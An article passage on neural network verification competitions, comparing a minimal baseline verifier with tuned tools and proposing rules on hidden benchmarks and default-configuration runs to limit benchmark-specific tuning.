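SuperSimple, Kaulen's minimal verifier, does not use branch and bound and ran without a graphics card. Kaulen entered it to expose poorly configured rivals, to show what a non-expert can achieve with little effort, and to identify benchmarks that have become too easy.

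SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. The first figure is inflated by one benchmark, safeNLP, where SuperSimple found all 662 counterexamples. On the remaining benchmarks, it found about 66% as many as α,β-CROWN. A simple attack can therefore find many of the counterexamples, but most proofs need more elaborate methods, which have many settings.

SuperSimple's results on individual benchmarks are more useful for judging configuration. On a benchmark of networks that detect malware, it solved 149 of 150 instances, while α,β-CROWN solved all 150, vibecheck 148, PyRAT 146, CORA 126, and the new verifier n2v only 60. The benchmark therefore hardly distinguishes the best tools any more, and a difference of one or three instances means little. But a tool that solves 60 instances when a very simple program solves 149 almost certainly has a problem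 that its developers could fix.

On the benchmark proposed by the CORA team, SuperSimple solved 147 of the 180 instances and CORA solved 140. Both proved 21 properties, but SuperSimple found seven more counterexamples, so CORA's developers should look first at their counterexample search. Comparison with SuperSimple doesn't show whether they should change a setting or the method itself, and it doesn't reveal bad configuration in a tool that still does better than SuperSimple.

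### A competition without a ranking

ARCH-COMP, a yearly event for tools that verify systems with continuous motion, has a category for neural network controllers. Tools in this category have to enclose every state that a system such as a car could reach over a period of time while a network steers it, whereas tools in VNN-COMP usually have to check a network's output only once for each input. The user therefore has to choose further settings, including the length of each time step. Shorter steps usually give tighter bounds on the motion but take more computation.

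ARCH-COMP's organizers call it a friendly competition and don't rank the tools. Without a ranking, teams have less reason to tune for small gains, and readers are less likely to treat a small difference as a victory. But some teams may still spend far more time tuning their tools than others. CORA and NNV have taken part in both competitions.

### Could a competition restrict tuning?

Competitions could add a separate track in which each tool must use one configuration for all benchmarks. NeuralSAT could enter it unchanged. The results would help people who want to run a verifier on their own network without first studying its options.

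The rule would be hard to enforce, because a developer could move the settings from configuration files into the program. Some automatic choices, such as splitting the input box whenever a network has fewer than ten inputs, are good design and would benefit users. But one that applies only to networks with five inputs and 300 neurons is really a setting for ACAS Xu. There is no obvious line between these two cases, and organisers would have to read the code of every entry to tell them apart, including PyRAT's, which isn't public.

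Testing on unseen networks prevents developers from including settings for specific networks, so they have to write rules that work for a whole class of networks. At present, at least five regular benchmarks, including TinyImageNet and VGGNet16, each consist of a single network, so testing on new random images can't show whether a tool's settings work on other networks.

For some benchmarks, the organisers could easily generate new networks after the submission deadline. The SAT ReLU benchmark turns random logical formulas into networks, so they could generate another hundred. The ReluSplitter benchmark rewrites existing networks into equivalent ones that are harder to verify because more of their neurons are unstable, although settings tuned for the original network might still suit the rewritten one.

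Training new image classifiers takes longer, and someone has to keep them secret. That person shouldn't belong to a competing team, which could be hard to arrange in a field where so many organisers enter tools. Secrecy can also cause failures unrelated to tuning. Agate, for instance, didn't support networks in which the shape of an output depends on the input, so it would fail on a hidden network of this kind whatever its settings. Proposers could prevent most of these failures by publishing one sample network in advance, with the same kinds of layers as the hidden ones.

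There is also a case for keeping the present rules. An engineer who has to certify one network for an aircraft will be willing to spend a month tuning a verifier for it. That engineer needs to know the best result experts can get on a known network, which a ban on tuning would hide. Someone who trains a new network every week has more use for results on unseen networks. A competition with a track for each would serve both, but it would need more work from its organisers, who already spend a lot on computing.

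A cheaper step would be to run each entry twice on the existing benchmarks, once with the team's settings and once with the tool's defaults. The time limits of all the 2026 benchmarks add up to 147.5 hours. In 2022, Müller and colleagues gave a price of about three dollars an hour for most machines. At that price, a second run would cost at most about $440 per tool, or less than $6,000 for all thirteen. Teams could also do the second run themselves, since Ladner and colleagues have published the evaluation platform for use on private servers.

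Some defaults would still suit the benchmarks better than others, and teams might start to tune their defaults for the competition. But the difference between the default and tuned runs would show how much each tool depends on its developers' settings, and on which benchmarks. Papers that reuse the competition's benchmarks could also report the published default result alongside the tuned one.
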